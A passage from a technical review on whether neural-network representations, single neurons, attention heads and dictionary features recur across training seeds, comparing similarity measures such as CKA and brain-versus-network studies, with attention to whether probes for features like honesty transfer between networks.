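CKA's insensitivity to deleted directions follows from its formula. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most, next most, and so on. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along these directions in the two networks, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along direction i in one and direction j in the other, then

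CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

CKA weights each match between a direction in one network and a direction in the other by the product of their variances. For example, two networks might share one direction with a variance of 100, while each also has 50 directions with a variance of 1 that match nothing in the other. Their CKA would be 10,000/10,050, or 0.995, although 50 of the 51 directions in each network don't match. If one network represents honesty along one of those 50 directions, the near-perfect CKA gives no reason to expect the other network to represent it.

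Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. In a 64-unit layer near the end of their classifiers, networks trained from two different seeds shared a space of only about ten dimensions, matching the number of image categories. A similarity score computed from that layer mostly reflects how the networks arrange the categories, but a monitor may rely on a much weaker feature.

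### Identical features with a low score

CKA can also understate how similar two networks are. Networks may store more features than they have units by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it can work if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, asked what happens when two networks store exactly the same features but arrange them differently.

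In one model, a network's activation vector is y = Az, where z lists the strengths of N features and A is a matrix that compresses them into m units. Two features interfere when their directions overlap, and the matrix G = AᵀA records these overlaps. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear CKA depends only on how similar the two networks' G matrices are. If each network packs its features at random, the expected score is roughly m/(m + N). Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would then score about 0.09.

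If no more than ten features are active at a time, the theory of compressed sensing suggests that a number of units on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or about 46, is enough to recover them. Liu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that sparse autoencoders could recover the features and restore most of the similarity. They also found cases in which CKA ranked pairs of networks in the wrong order, giving two networks with only some features in common a higher score than two heavily compressed networks with identical features.

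In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found the same problem in RSA, linear regression and unit matching. Scores typically rose when they replaced a toy network's units with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Random packing is a worst case, and networks with the same design and data may pack their features in related ways. Liu and colleagues found the expected pattern in pretrained image models. For most pairs, sparse features from one model predicted the other's activations better than the raw activations did. But they trained the sparse autoencoders jointly on both models, which encourages a common set of features.

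### Disagreement on the ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks, using six tests. Two tests used networks that differed only in their seeds, and checked whether pairs that a measure scored as less similar also differed more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three checked whether a measure could separate groups of networks trained on randomized labels, misleading shortcuts or altered inputs. The last checked whether a measure scored layers further apart in a network as less similar.

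No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Neighbor overlap ranked first for image models, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

Similarity measures can give very different results even for a single set of networks. For BERT models that classified movie reviews, the correlation between similarity scores and agreement in the models' outputs was 0.54 for neighbor overlap, 0.48 for CKA and −0.01 for one-to-one unit matching. For PWCCA it was −0.32, so pairs rated as more similar tended to agree less in their outputs, although PWCCA put the layers of the same models in perfect order.

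Small choices in preparing the data can also change the results. For one type of graph network, Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output when Klabunde and colleagues first rescaled both layers to the same total size, and −0.18 when they did not. More recently, Khandait and Gerken extended CKA to compare several layers at once and reported the best results so far on parts of the benchmark (*From Layers to Networks*, 2026).

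### What a high score justifies

The choice of measure should depend on how someone intends to read the second network. Suppose we fit the best linear readout to each network separately, using the same random target values for the inputs and a suitable penalty on large weights. Harvey and colleagues showed that linear CKA equals the agreement between the two readouts' outputs, averaged over many such targets and normalized. CCA is the same average with a different penalty. A high score therefore suggests that newly fitted probes will behave alike in both networks, although a particular probe may still disagree because the score is an average. A small Procrustes distance is stronger evidence because it guarantees that the fitted readouts agree closely on average, which they can also do when the distance isn't small.

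A developer may instead want to convert an old probe with an alignment map. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measured how well one layer's activations could be reconstructed from another's using only certain kinds of map. Among simple image classifiers, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well a rotation with rescaling worked (R² = 0.94 and 0.91), while SVCCA tracked it less closely (0.65). Allowing any linear map always made the layers look at least as similar as a rotation with rescaling did. A more flexible map can therefore work where a rotation fails, but the developer would have to fit it on examples from both networks.

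The table applies this reasoning to each measure. Its entries assume that there are enough inputs to avoid the biases above and that the feature is strong enough to affect the score.

| Measure | What it ignores | Readout that a high score would support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of same-numbered units | Each unit's scale and average value | A fixed readout, provided the units' scales and averages also agree |
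| One-to-one unit matching | The same, plus the order of units | An old readout with its weights moved to the matching units and rescaled |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (after rescaling) | Rotation, reflection, average position and overall scale | An old probe converted by the rotation that the calculation supplies |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, average position and overall scale | A probe fitted again on the new network, or an old one converted by a separately fitted rotation |
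| RSA and representational consistency (Euclidean distances) | Rotation, reflection, average position and overall scale | A readout based on an input's distances from a set of reference inputs |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | A probe fitted again, or an old one converted by a general linear map |
| SVCCA | The directions it discards, and any invertible linear map that doesn't change which directions it keeps | The same as for CCA, but only for features in the directions it keeps |
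| PWCCA | Most effects of an invertible linear map, except on its weights | The same as for CCA, mainly for features that account for much of the activity |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | Everything except which inputs are closest together | A readout that labels an input by its nearest labeled examples in the new network |

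## Differences between seeds compared with differences between brains

A similarity score between two networks is hard to interpret without a baseline. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brains, and some now use the same tools to measure both networks and brains. Whether networks trained from different seeds appear to differ more than individual brains do depends on the level of detail researchers examine and how they handle noise in brain recordings.

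### Ten copies of one image classifier

In the founding study, Mehrer and colleagues trained the ten copies described earlier, of a nine-layer image classifier called All-CNN-C, on CIFAR-10. They also trained ten copies of a seven-layer design, All-CNN-7. They trained every copy of a design on the same images in the same order. They then calculated the representational consistency of all 45 pairs of copies at every layer, using 100 test images from each of the ten categories.

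The first layers had nearly identical geometry, and the differences grew with depth. Shared variance fell to 71 percent in All-CNN-7 and to 44 percent in the last layer of All-CNN-C. In the later part of All-CNN-C, different layers of one copy could be more alike than the same layer in two copies. The researchers also trained ten copies of AlexNet, a larger design that neuroscientists often use to predict brain activity, on ImageNet. Its consistency was lowest in layer fc6, at 62 percent, but was 84 percent in the next-to-last layer, so consistency doesn't always decline steadily with depth.

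To judge the size of the effect, Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on completely separate sets of pictures from the same categories. This reduced consistency about as much as changing the starting weights did. Changing the task can have a larger effect. In *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* (2026), small networks learned either to name handwritten digits or to tell odd digits from even ones. The average difference between hidden layers, measured as 1 − CKA, was 0.20 for networks with the same task and different seeds, and 0.33 for networks with different tasks. Networks with different tasks ended up clearly separated even if they had started from identical weights.

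Across Mehrer and colleagues' copies, the positions of category centers matched much better than the positions of individual images. A category's center is the average activation vector of its images. The table compares the match for centers and for individual images in the last layer of All-CNN-C, under two distance measures.

| Distance measure | Individual images | Category centers |
|---|---|---|
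| Correlation distance | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Averaging alone can't explain why the centers matched so well, because the centers of randomly assembled groups of images matched significantly less well. Training pushes a network to separate cats from trucks, but it does little to constrain where one cat picture lies relative to another.

The 44 percent figure also depends on the choice of distance. Correlation distance, the usual choice in neuroscience, is low when two activation vectors have the same pattern of high and low values across units. Unlike Euclidean distance, it can change when a layer is rotated, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from rotations that don't affect the network's answers. Subtracting each unit's average activation before computing the distance raised consistency slightly. But Euclidean distance depends on the overall strength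 of the activations, which can hide finer differences.

Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, made the copies more alike. With 60 percent of units switched off, shared variance in the last layer rose from 44 to about 65 percent, and it reached 68 percent when the researchers also kept dropout on during testing and averaged the distances over ten samples. Dropout packed each category's images more tightly around its center, and since the centers already matched across copies, the whole arrangement matched better. At 80 percent dropout, the centers matched less well (0.74 instead of 0.88) and overall consistency fell again.

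Networks with different random starting weights grew less alike in their last layer as they learned the same task. Consistency in that layer was high after the first pass through the training data and then fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. After about 50 of the 350 passes, each network had settled into its own arrangement, which it largely kept.

When a neuroscientist compares a single network with brain data, a good or bad fit may be partly due to the seed. Mehrer and colleagues recommend training a group of networks and basing conclusions on the group, as researchers do with experimental participants. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* takes this approach. It trains 50 copies of a network to choose between simple and complex explanations of data, then analyzes their choices with the same statistical method it uses for people.

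Researchers who rely on published networks often have only one copy of each. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* acknowledges this limitation but argues that it matters less for visual areas that early and middle layers predict best. The AlexNet layer that best predicted monkey V4 had a consistency above 0.95 in Mehrer and colleagues' data.

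### Traits and states

Psychologists distinguish a person's lasting traits from passing states, such as being tired. A group at Vanderbilt University has applied this distinction to neural networks. In earlier work on small networks, the group varied the starting weights and the order of the training images, and argued that a difference between networks is meaningful only if it exceeds a baseline comparable to a change of state. In *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) built such a baseline from harmless image transformations of the kind used to add variety to training data. There is little reason to call a difference between two networks a trait if slightly altering the images changes a single network's responses at least as much.

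One study tested 19 models from several families, including ResNets and transformers, on 50 sets of images and 100 sets of transformations chosen to keep classification performance above 95 percent. A model's design accounted for 96.5 percent of the variance in how much its geometry shifted, compared with 1.3 percent for the choice of images and 2.3 percent for the choice of transformations. For most pairs of models, especially those with very different designs, the difference between the models was larger than the shift caused by transforming the images or by substituting other images from the same categories.

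The 2026 result therefore supports describing differences between designs as traits. Two seeds of one design are a harder case because they have much more in common, and Mehrer and colleagues did not compare their copies with a baseline of this kind. Their copies did keep distinct arrangements through about 300 more passes of training, so the differences were at least not momentary. Because the baseline varies so much between designs, applying the test to seeds would require measuring the baseline separately for each design.

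### Behavior of individual networks and people

Differences in internal geometry do not necessarily affect behavior. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) tested for an effect using three tasks that people had already done: sorting objects into 16 categories (36 people), recognizing eight digits (60 people) and judging the tilt of a striped patch (20 people). For each task and network design, they trained as many copies as there were people, to about the same overall accuracy.

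On new images, some copies were reliably more accurate than others or consistently favored certain answers, as some people do. The average image-by-image correlation between two copies' responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the measure of behavior. Raw correlations between people would not be directly comparable, because a person may respond differently to the same difficult image on two occasions. This would lower the correlation between two people even if they perceived the images in the same way.

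*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* (2025) matched individual networks to individual people. The researchers recorded the accuracy, confidence and response times of 60 people on a digit recognition task, and trained 60 copies of each of three network designs. Some copies consistently resembled a particular person more than other copies did. A copy that resembled someone on one measure also tended to resemble them on the others, and using these matches improved predictions of that person's responses. This resemblance is in behavior, so it doesn't show that the network and the person represent digits in the same way.

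Variation among networks doesn't always follow the same pattern as variation among people. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (2026), people and networks learned from examples presented in various orders. The networks' scores tended to vary more under the orders that produced higher average scores, while people's scores varied by about the same amount regardless of order.

### Decision variables in monkeys and networks

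Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, put brains and networks on one scale by comparing only the part of each representation that bears on a particular decision. For a pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction that best separated the two in the responses of one subject, either a brain or a network. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which indicates how strongly the responses favor one category over the other. They did the same for a second subject and correlated the two sets of decision variables within each category. A high correlation means that the cars with more chair-like responses in one subject tend to have more chair-like responses in the other.

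Noise in neural recordings lowers such correlations. To correct for it, Qian and colleagues split each subject's neurons, or each network's units, into two halves and calculated a decision variable from each half. The corrected score is

ρ = r_cross / r_self,

where r_cross is the typical correlation between a half from one subject and a half from the other, and r_self is the typical correlation between two halves of the same subject. Both are geometric means. If halves from different monkeys correlate at 0.36 and halves from the same monkey at 0.60, the corrected score is 0.60.

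The monkey data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images. The researchers used 100 neurons from each animal, in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area important for recognizing objects. They averaged each neuron's response to an image over 50 presentations.

| Pair | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| A monkey and a network trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
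| A monkey and a network trained to resist deceptive image changes | 0.27 |
| A monkey and a network trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Two networks trained to resist deceptive image changes | 0.69 |

Ordinary ImageNet networks were about as similar to one another as the two monkeys were. These figures are more comparable than most because the researchers used the same images, calculation and noise correction throughout. But the study included only two monkeys, so it gives one figure for similarity between brains and can't show how typical that figure is. The 43 ordinary networks also differed in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeds. Networks from the same family were more alike than those from different families, which suggests that two seeds of one design would be even more alike.

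For the monkeys, the correlation was 0.63 in V4 and 0.41 in IT. This drop resembles the growing disagreement between seeds in later layers, although two animals are too few to establish a pattern.

Earlier behavioral studies found that networks were much more consistent with one another than people were. Qian and colleagues traced much of this contrast to the rule that turned the networks' outputs into choices. The rule combined the probabilities of related ImageNet categories into probabilities for broader categories, which biased many networks toward the same answers. When the researchers instead fitted a new classifier to each subject's responses in the monkey dataset, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.23 between networks and was 0.22 between the monkeys. The method used to turn outputs into choices can therefore make networks look more alike than their internal representations are.

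### Predicting one brain from another

Neuroscientists also use one animal's responses to predict another's. The accuracy of these predictions can serve as a ceiling for models, since it would be unreasonable to expect a network to match a monkey's brain better than another monkey's brain does.

Kar (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared IT responses to 640 images in eight macaques. Some neurons had nearly identical counterparts in other animals, but the overall one-to-one match was incomplete. A linear regression that predicted each neuron's responses from many neurons in another animal explained about 60 percent of the variance, even after correcting for the limited number of recorded neurons. Kar compared these results with artificial data made from a network's activations. In these data, one "animal" was an exact copy of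 another, a linear transformation of it, a nonlinear transformation or a mixture. The differences between the monkeys looked like a mixture. If so, no linear map could fully convert one monkey's IT responses into another's.

This 60 percent is not directly comparable with the 44 percent from All-CNN-C, because Kar's regression could reweight one animal's neurons to fit the other's, whereas representational consistency compares two sets of distances without any fitting.

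Human brains can look much more alike than networks trained from different seeds. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) studied regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, using functional MRI (fMRI) scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. Between people, the median correlation of a region's average response to each photograph was 0.98 for faces, 0.99 for bodies and 1.01 for scenes. The median correlations for the distances between response patterns were 0.99, 1.09 and 1.02, respectively. Some figures exceed 1 because they were divided by an estimate of the scans' reliability to correct for noise.

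The researchers then looked for units with the same preferences in 36 trained networks. Even in the network that matched people best, the correlation of distances was below the human level by 0.43 for faces, 0.62 for bodies and 0.75 for scenes. The networks also differed more from one another than the people did, but they had different designs and training, so these differences can't be attributed to seeds.

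The nearest equivalent for seeds is the Euclidean figure from Mehrer and colleagues, because Dipani and Ratan Murty also used Euclidean distances. That figure, a shared variance of 0.74, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 between seeds, compared with about 1 between people. Taken literally, this would mean that two people's face regions are more alike than two seeds of one classifier. However, the two studies used different images, and an fMRI measurement pools the activity of many neurons, which can hide differences that single-neuron recordings would reveal. The noise correction can't recover those differences.

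The answer also depends on which features of the response researchers examine. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI data from eight people to find patterns of activity in early and intermediate visual areas that recurred reliably when the same person saw the same image again. It then measured how much of each pattern a prediction from another person's brain could recover, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The score was 0.96 for the most reliable pattern and 0.87 for the ten most reliable together, with more weight on the more reliable ones. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained one predicted a person's responses about equally well but recovered different patterns, so two sources can reach the same fraction of a ceiling by predicting different parts of the response.

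*Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2025) examined the brain activity of 207 pairs of unrelated people during 23 task conditions, including gambling, memory and social tasks. In each of 518 regions, the researchers compared where the activity occurred and, separately, how strongly the region distinguished each condition from the others. In regions far removed from the senses, the locations differed more between people, but the pattern of distinctions was more alike. The researchers explicitly liken this to networks that start from different random weights and arrive at similar geometries.

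Their result appears to conflict with the finding that seeds diverge most in later layers, but the two studies worked at different levels of detail. Gambling and remembering are broad conditions, closer to an image classifier's category centers than to its individual pictures, and the centers also matched well across seeds. The same combination of shared geometry and differing locations lets researchers rotate people's brain responses into a common space, a method called hyperalignment.

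### Noise in recordings and variation between seeds

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, propose including both brain noise and seed variation in the ceiling for a model. If r_xx is the correlation between networks trained from different seeds and r_yy is the reliability of the brain data, the highest correlation to expect between network and brain is

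√(r_xx · r_yy).

With values of 0.64 and 0.81, for example, the ceiling is 0.72. A score well below the ceiling suggests a real difference between the networks and the brain, but a score close to it doesn't show whether they differ, because the measurements may be too unreliable to tell.

The two quantities under the square root differ in kind, however. Averaging more repetitions reduces the noise in a brain scan. Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, and two seeds still differ. Treating that difference as unreliability makes sense when the question is about a network design in general, but not when someone wants to read a feature in one particular network.

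In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Chen and Bonner examined which parts of a network recur across seeds. They took 20 copies of a ResNet trained from different seeds and split each layer's activity into its principal components, 36,596 in all. For each component, they measured how well linear regression could predict it from the other copies and, separately, from the fMRI responses of eight people.

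Most components were particular to one copy, with scores near zero. Brain activity best predicted the few that recurred across copies, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two scores. This was partly because high-variance components tend to do well on both, but a correlation of 0.29 remained after the researchers controlled for each component's rank by variance. Components shared by untrained networks were much less brain-like than those shared by trained ones. Across networks with various seeds, designs and tasks, keeping only the most widely shared components, fewer than ten of them, had little effect on a network's similarity to the brain.

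This result gives less reason to worry that a good fit to brain data might be due to a lucky seed. If the components that fit the brain are mostly the ones that seeds share, the fit may be fairly stable across seeds even though much else inside the network varies. For the same reason, a network's resemblance to the brain is weak evidence of whether a less prominent feature will recur in another training run.

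### Language models and brain data

Yang, Yu and colleagues compared language models with brains in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026). They taught an artificial language to 102 adults over seven days and scanned their brains on the first day. They also trained small two-layer transformers on the same language, some to predict the next word and others to judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

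The prediction-trained model accounted for the largest unique share of the brain activity that learners had in common. But brain patterns related to the grammar-judging model better predicted who would handle new sentences best on day seven. Yang and colleagues thus looked to what people learn from as a possible source of individual differences, whereas the digit study reproduced such differences by changing only the starting weights.

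*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used brain recordings of people reading or listening to compare models trained on simple English stories with models trained on code and with untrained models. It averaged each model's score over all twelve of its blocks, to avoid picking a favorable one afterward, and treated each seed as a separate observation in its significance tests. The tests therefore indicate whether a difference between kinds of training would recur with new seeds, but not whether it would recur with new people. Three of the brain datasets came from only five people each, and one of these had been averaged into a single response per sentence.

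## Whether single neurons and attention heads recur across seeds

A high similarity score for a layer does not show whether any particular neuron in it has a counterpart in another network. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for counterparts in four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. The researchers recorded each unit's activations on a large set of test images, then correlated them with those of every unit in the same layer of another copy.

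### Three ways to match units

Li and colleagues first looked for one-to-one matches between units. Some units in the first layer had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while for others the best match had a correlation of about 0.3. Good matches were much rarer in later layers.

| Layer | Units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 92 |
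| 5 | 75 |

One possible reason is that networks have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with an unrelated one.

Li and colleagues therefore tried one-to-many matching, in which they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they did not know why.

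They also tried many-to-many matching, which groups units from both networks. In the first layer, for example, they found four units in one copy that spanned the same four-dimensional space as four units in the other, but the individual units divided that space differently. A readout that relied on one of these units would need a small alignment map for the group. Kar's macaques showed a similar mix of matched and unmatched neurons.

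Training does not necessarily make units match better across seeds. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two ResNets as closely as possible and averaged the correlations over all layers. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained networks with random weights. The average can hide a few excellent matches, but this finding shows why a raw correlation needs a baseline.

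### A score for universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different seeds, using a score that includes a baseline. Each copy has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons, which are the hidden units inside the transformer's blocks. The researchers recorded activations on 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four.

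For neuron i, they took the highest correlation with any neuron j in another copy m. They then repeated the search after multiplying the activations in each of that copy's layers by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The difference, averaged over the four other copies, is the excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over m of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_rotated(i, j)].

A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.75 and a rotated baseline of 0.20 would score 0.55. If single neurons had no special status in a layer (no privileged basis), rotating the activations would barely change the correlation, and the score would be close to zero.

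Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium passed. In GPT2-small, 4.16 percent of neurons passed, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

Neurons that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. A universal neuron's best match in the most similar copy had a correlation only 0.105 higher, on average, than its best match in the least similar copy. The best match also tended to be at a similar depth, so a search for a known neuron in a new copy could start in the nearby layers.

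Model size cannot fully explain the higher share of universal neurons in GPT2-small, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons but a share similar to GPT2-medium's. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow.

The baseline could also distort comparisons between model sizes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found such a problem when researchers correct the highest CKA over all pairs of layers for chance. The chance level of this maximum depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which can vary with model size. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. Excess correlation also subtracts one maximum from another. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.70 would pass with a baseline of 0.15 but fail with one of 0.25. So a comparison between sizes should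 report the raw correlations and baselines as well as the difference.

### What universal neurons do

Universal neurons are inactive on most inputs but occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activity of other neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, is usually distributed more like a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Because weight decay penalized large weights during training, their size suggests the neurons are useful.

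Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families with several hundred automated tests.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do |
|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to a particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | Respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma |
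| Position | Respond to a token's place in the text, mostly in the first three layers |
| Syntax | Respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms |
| Semantic | Respond to a topic or setting, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts |
| Prediction | Make a related set of next tokens more likely, such as years |
| Suppression | Make a related set of next tokens less likely |

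Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same network. The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, and some letters had several.

They also found neurons that control other parts of the network. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. It increases the size of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in the stream, which makes the model's predictions less confident. GPT2-small has a similar neuron.

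The mix of neuron types was more consistent across seeds than the individual neurons. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the end of the network. Two networks can therefore distribute these types across their layers in the same way even if most of their neurons have no close counterparts.

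Most of these families concern words, grammar and position, and none is as abstract as honesty. The automated tests could easily have missed neurons for abstract concepts, because semantic features are hard to label. But so few neurons are universal that a developer has little reason to expect one for the concept they care about. The concept may still recur as a direction spread over many neurons, which a comparison of single neurons cannot detect.

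### Emergence and removal

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT2-small through training. Using 5 million tokens, they compared one copy with each of the others, measured the share of neurons that counted as universal in each comparison, and averaged the shares. The average was 4.74 percent a quarter of the way through training and 5.71 percent three quarters of the way through. Changing the threshold for counting a neuron as universal had a larger effect than the additional training. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.33 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 percent with 0.6.

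More than 80 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure was above 90 percent, while the middle layers were less stable.

Setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero substantially changed the model's predictions. The effect was largest in the first layer, where unigram neurons are common. The paper also reports that removing all the other neurons, about 94 percent of the total, changed little.

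This second result is surprising, and the paper does not explain it. Measurements on newer models make it hard to accept as a general rule. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, and the smallest model needed the largest share. The neurons kept in that test could differ from token to token, whereas Nandan and colleagues kept the same 6 percent throughout. Nandan and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence that universal neurons matter than that the other neurons do not.

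### Attention heads

A transformer's blocks also contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. These weights form a table with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared these tables across seeds. Because the rows and columns are tokens, the tables are directly comparable without an alignment map. The researchers trained 26 configurations of small language models, with 50 seeds for each configuration of 2, 4 or 8 layers and five seeds for each 12-layer one. They scored each head as follows:

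1. Run the same prompt through two copies and calculate the cosine between a head's table in the first copy and each head's table in the same layer of the second.
2. Average each pair's cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which identifies the best-matching head.
4. Repeat this for the other copies and average the results.

Heads in the early and late layers recurred most reliably. In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so a head without a close match in its own layer usually had none in other layers either.

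Even unrelated heads can have similar tables, so these scores are not percentages of heads that recur. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. On a prompt of n tokens, their tables agree only for the first two tokens, which gives a cosine of 2/n, or 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attributed this to the greater variety of interactions in longer text, but part of the drop may occur because the similarity between unrelated heads can also fall with prompt length, as in this example.

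The score also has no chance baseline like the one for neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that heads often place all their attention on the first token, apparently to switch off. Two heads that are switched off have a cosine of 1, even if they behave differently when active. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. A head in a layer of similar heads is more likely to have a good match, so the dip in the middle may partly reflect how varied the heads in each layer are.

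Switching from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads under both optimizers, but the researchers measured it with CKA, which doesn't test for shared coordinates.

These findings matter for research on circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a model with four heads per layer, and asks what should happen if someone retrains the model from another seed. The heads' numbers mean little, because training treats all heads in a layer alike. Even if every retrained copy had exactly two such heads in layer 4, they would be heads 1 and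 2 in only one run out of six on average. A more useful claim would be that most copies have a head with this function at about this depth. Testing that claim requires several seeds. Bali and colleagues argue that circuits found in a single model should be tested this way before anyone relies on them. The test is especially important for circuits in the middle layers, where heads are least likely to have close counterparts in other runs.

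### Neurons that are easy to interpret

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

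Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two inputs that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John for both. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model were enough to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage rather than on random text.

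These experiments don't match neurons between copies of a model trained from different seeds, so they don't contradict the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2. A neuron can be easy to describe and still have no close counterpart in another network. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to sedans and taxis, while the nearest neuron in another responds to taxis and vans. If the three vehicles are equally common and rare overall, the two neurons' activations correlate at only about 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline puts that correlation below the threshold for universality, even though a person could describe both neurons perfectly.

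Cammarata's work on image models makes such differences plausible. Larger versions of one classifier had several neurons for particular kinds of car, where a smaller version had one for cars in general. Networks trained from different seeds might also divide the same subject in different ways. But Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in older image models to design flaws that newer designs have fixed, so neurons in modern networks might also match better across seeds than those in GPT-2. To find out, researchers would have to train a modern model from several seeds and repeat the matching.

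Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons between base models and their fine-tuned versions. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. This is encouraging for a monitor that must keep working after further training of the same model, but it is not evidence about models trained from new seeds.

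## Whether dictionary features recur across seeds

Few single neurons have close counterparts in another network, but features spread over many neurons might. Researchers usually look for such features with sparse autoencoders, also called dictionaries, and several studies report that many of the features change when the seed does. In the best-known of these studies, researchers trained several dictionaries on one finished network and changed only the dictionary seed, so the results measure the instability of the tool, not differences between networks.

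A developer who takes an honesty direction from one dictionary will get the same readings on that network whatever a second dictionary contains. But if dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree, the direction may be only one of several ways to divide up the network's activity, rather than a unit the network itself uses.

### Matching two dictionaries

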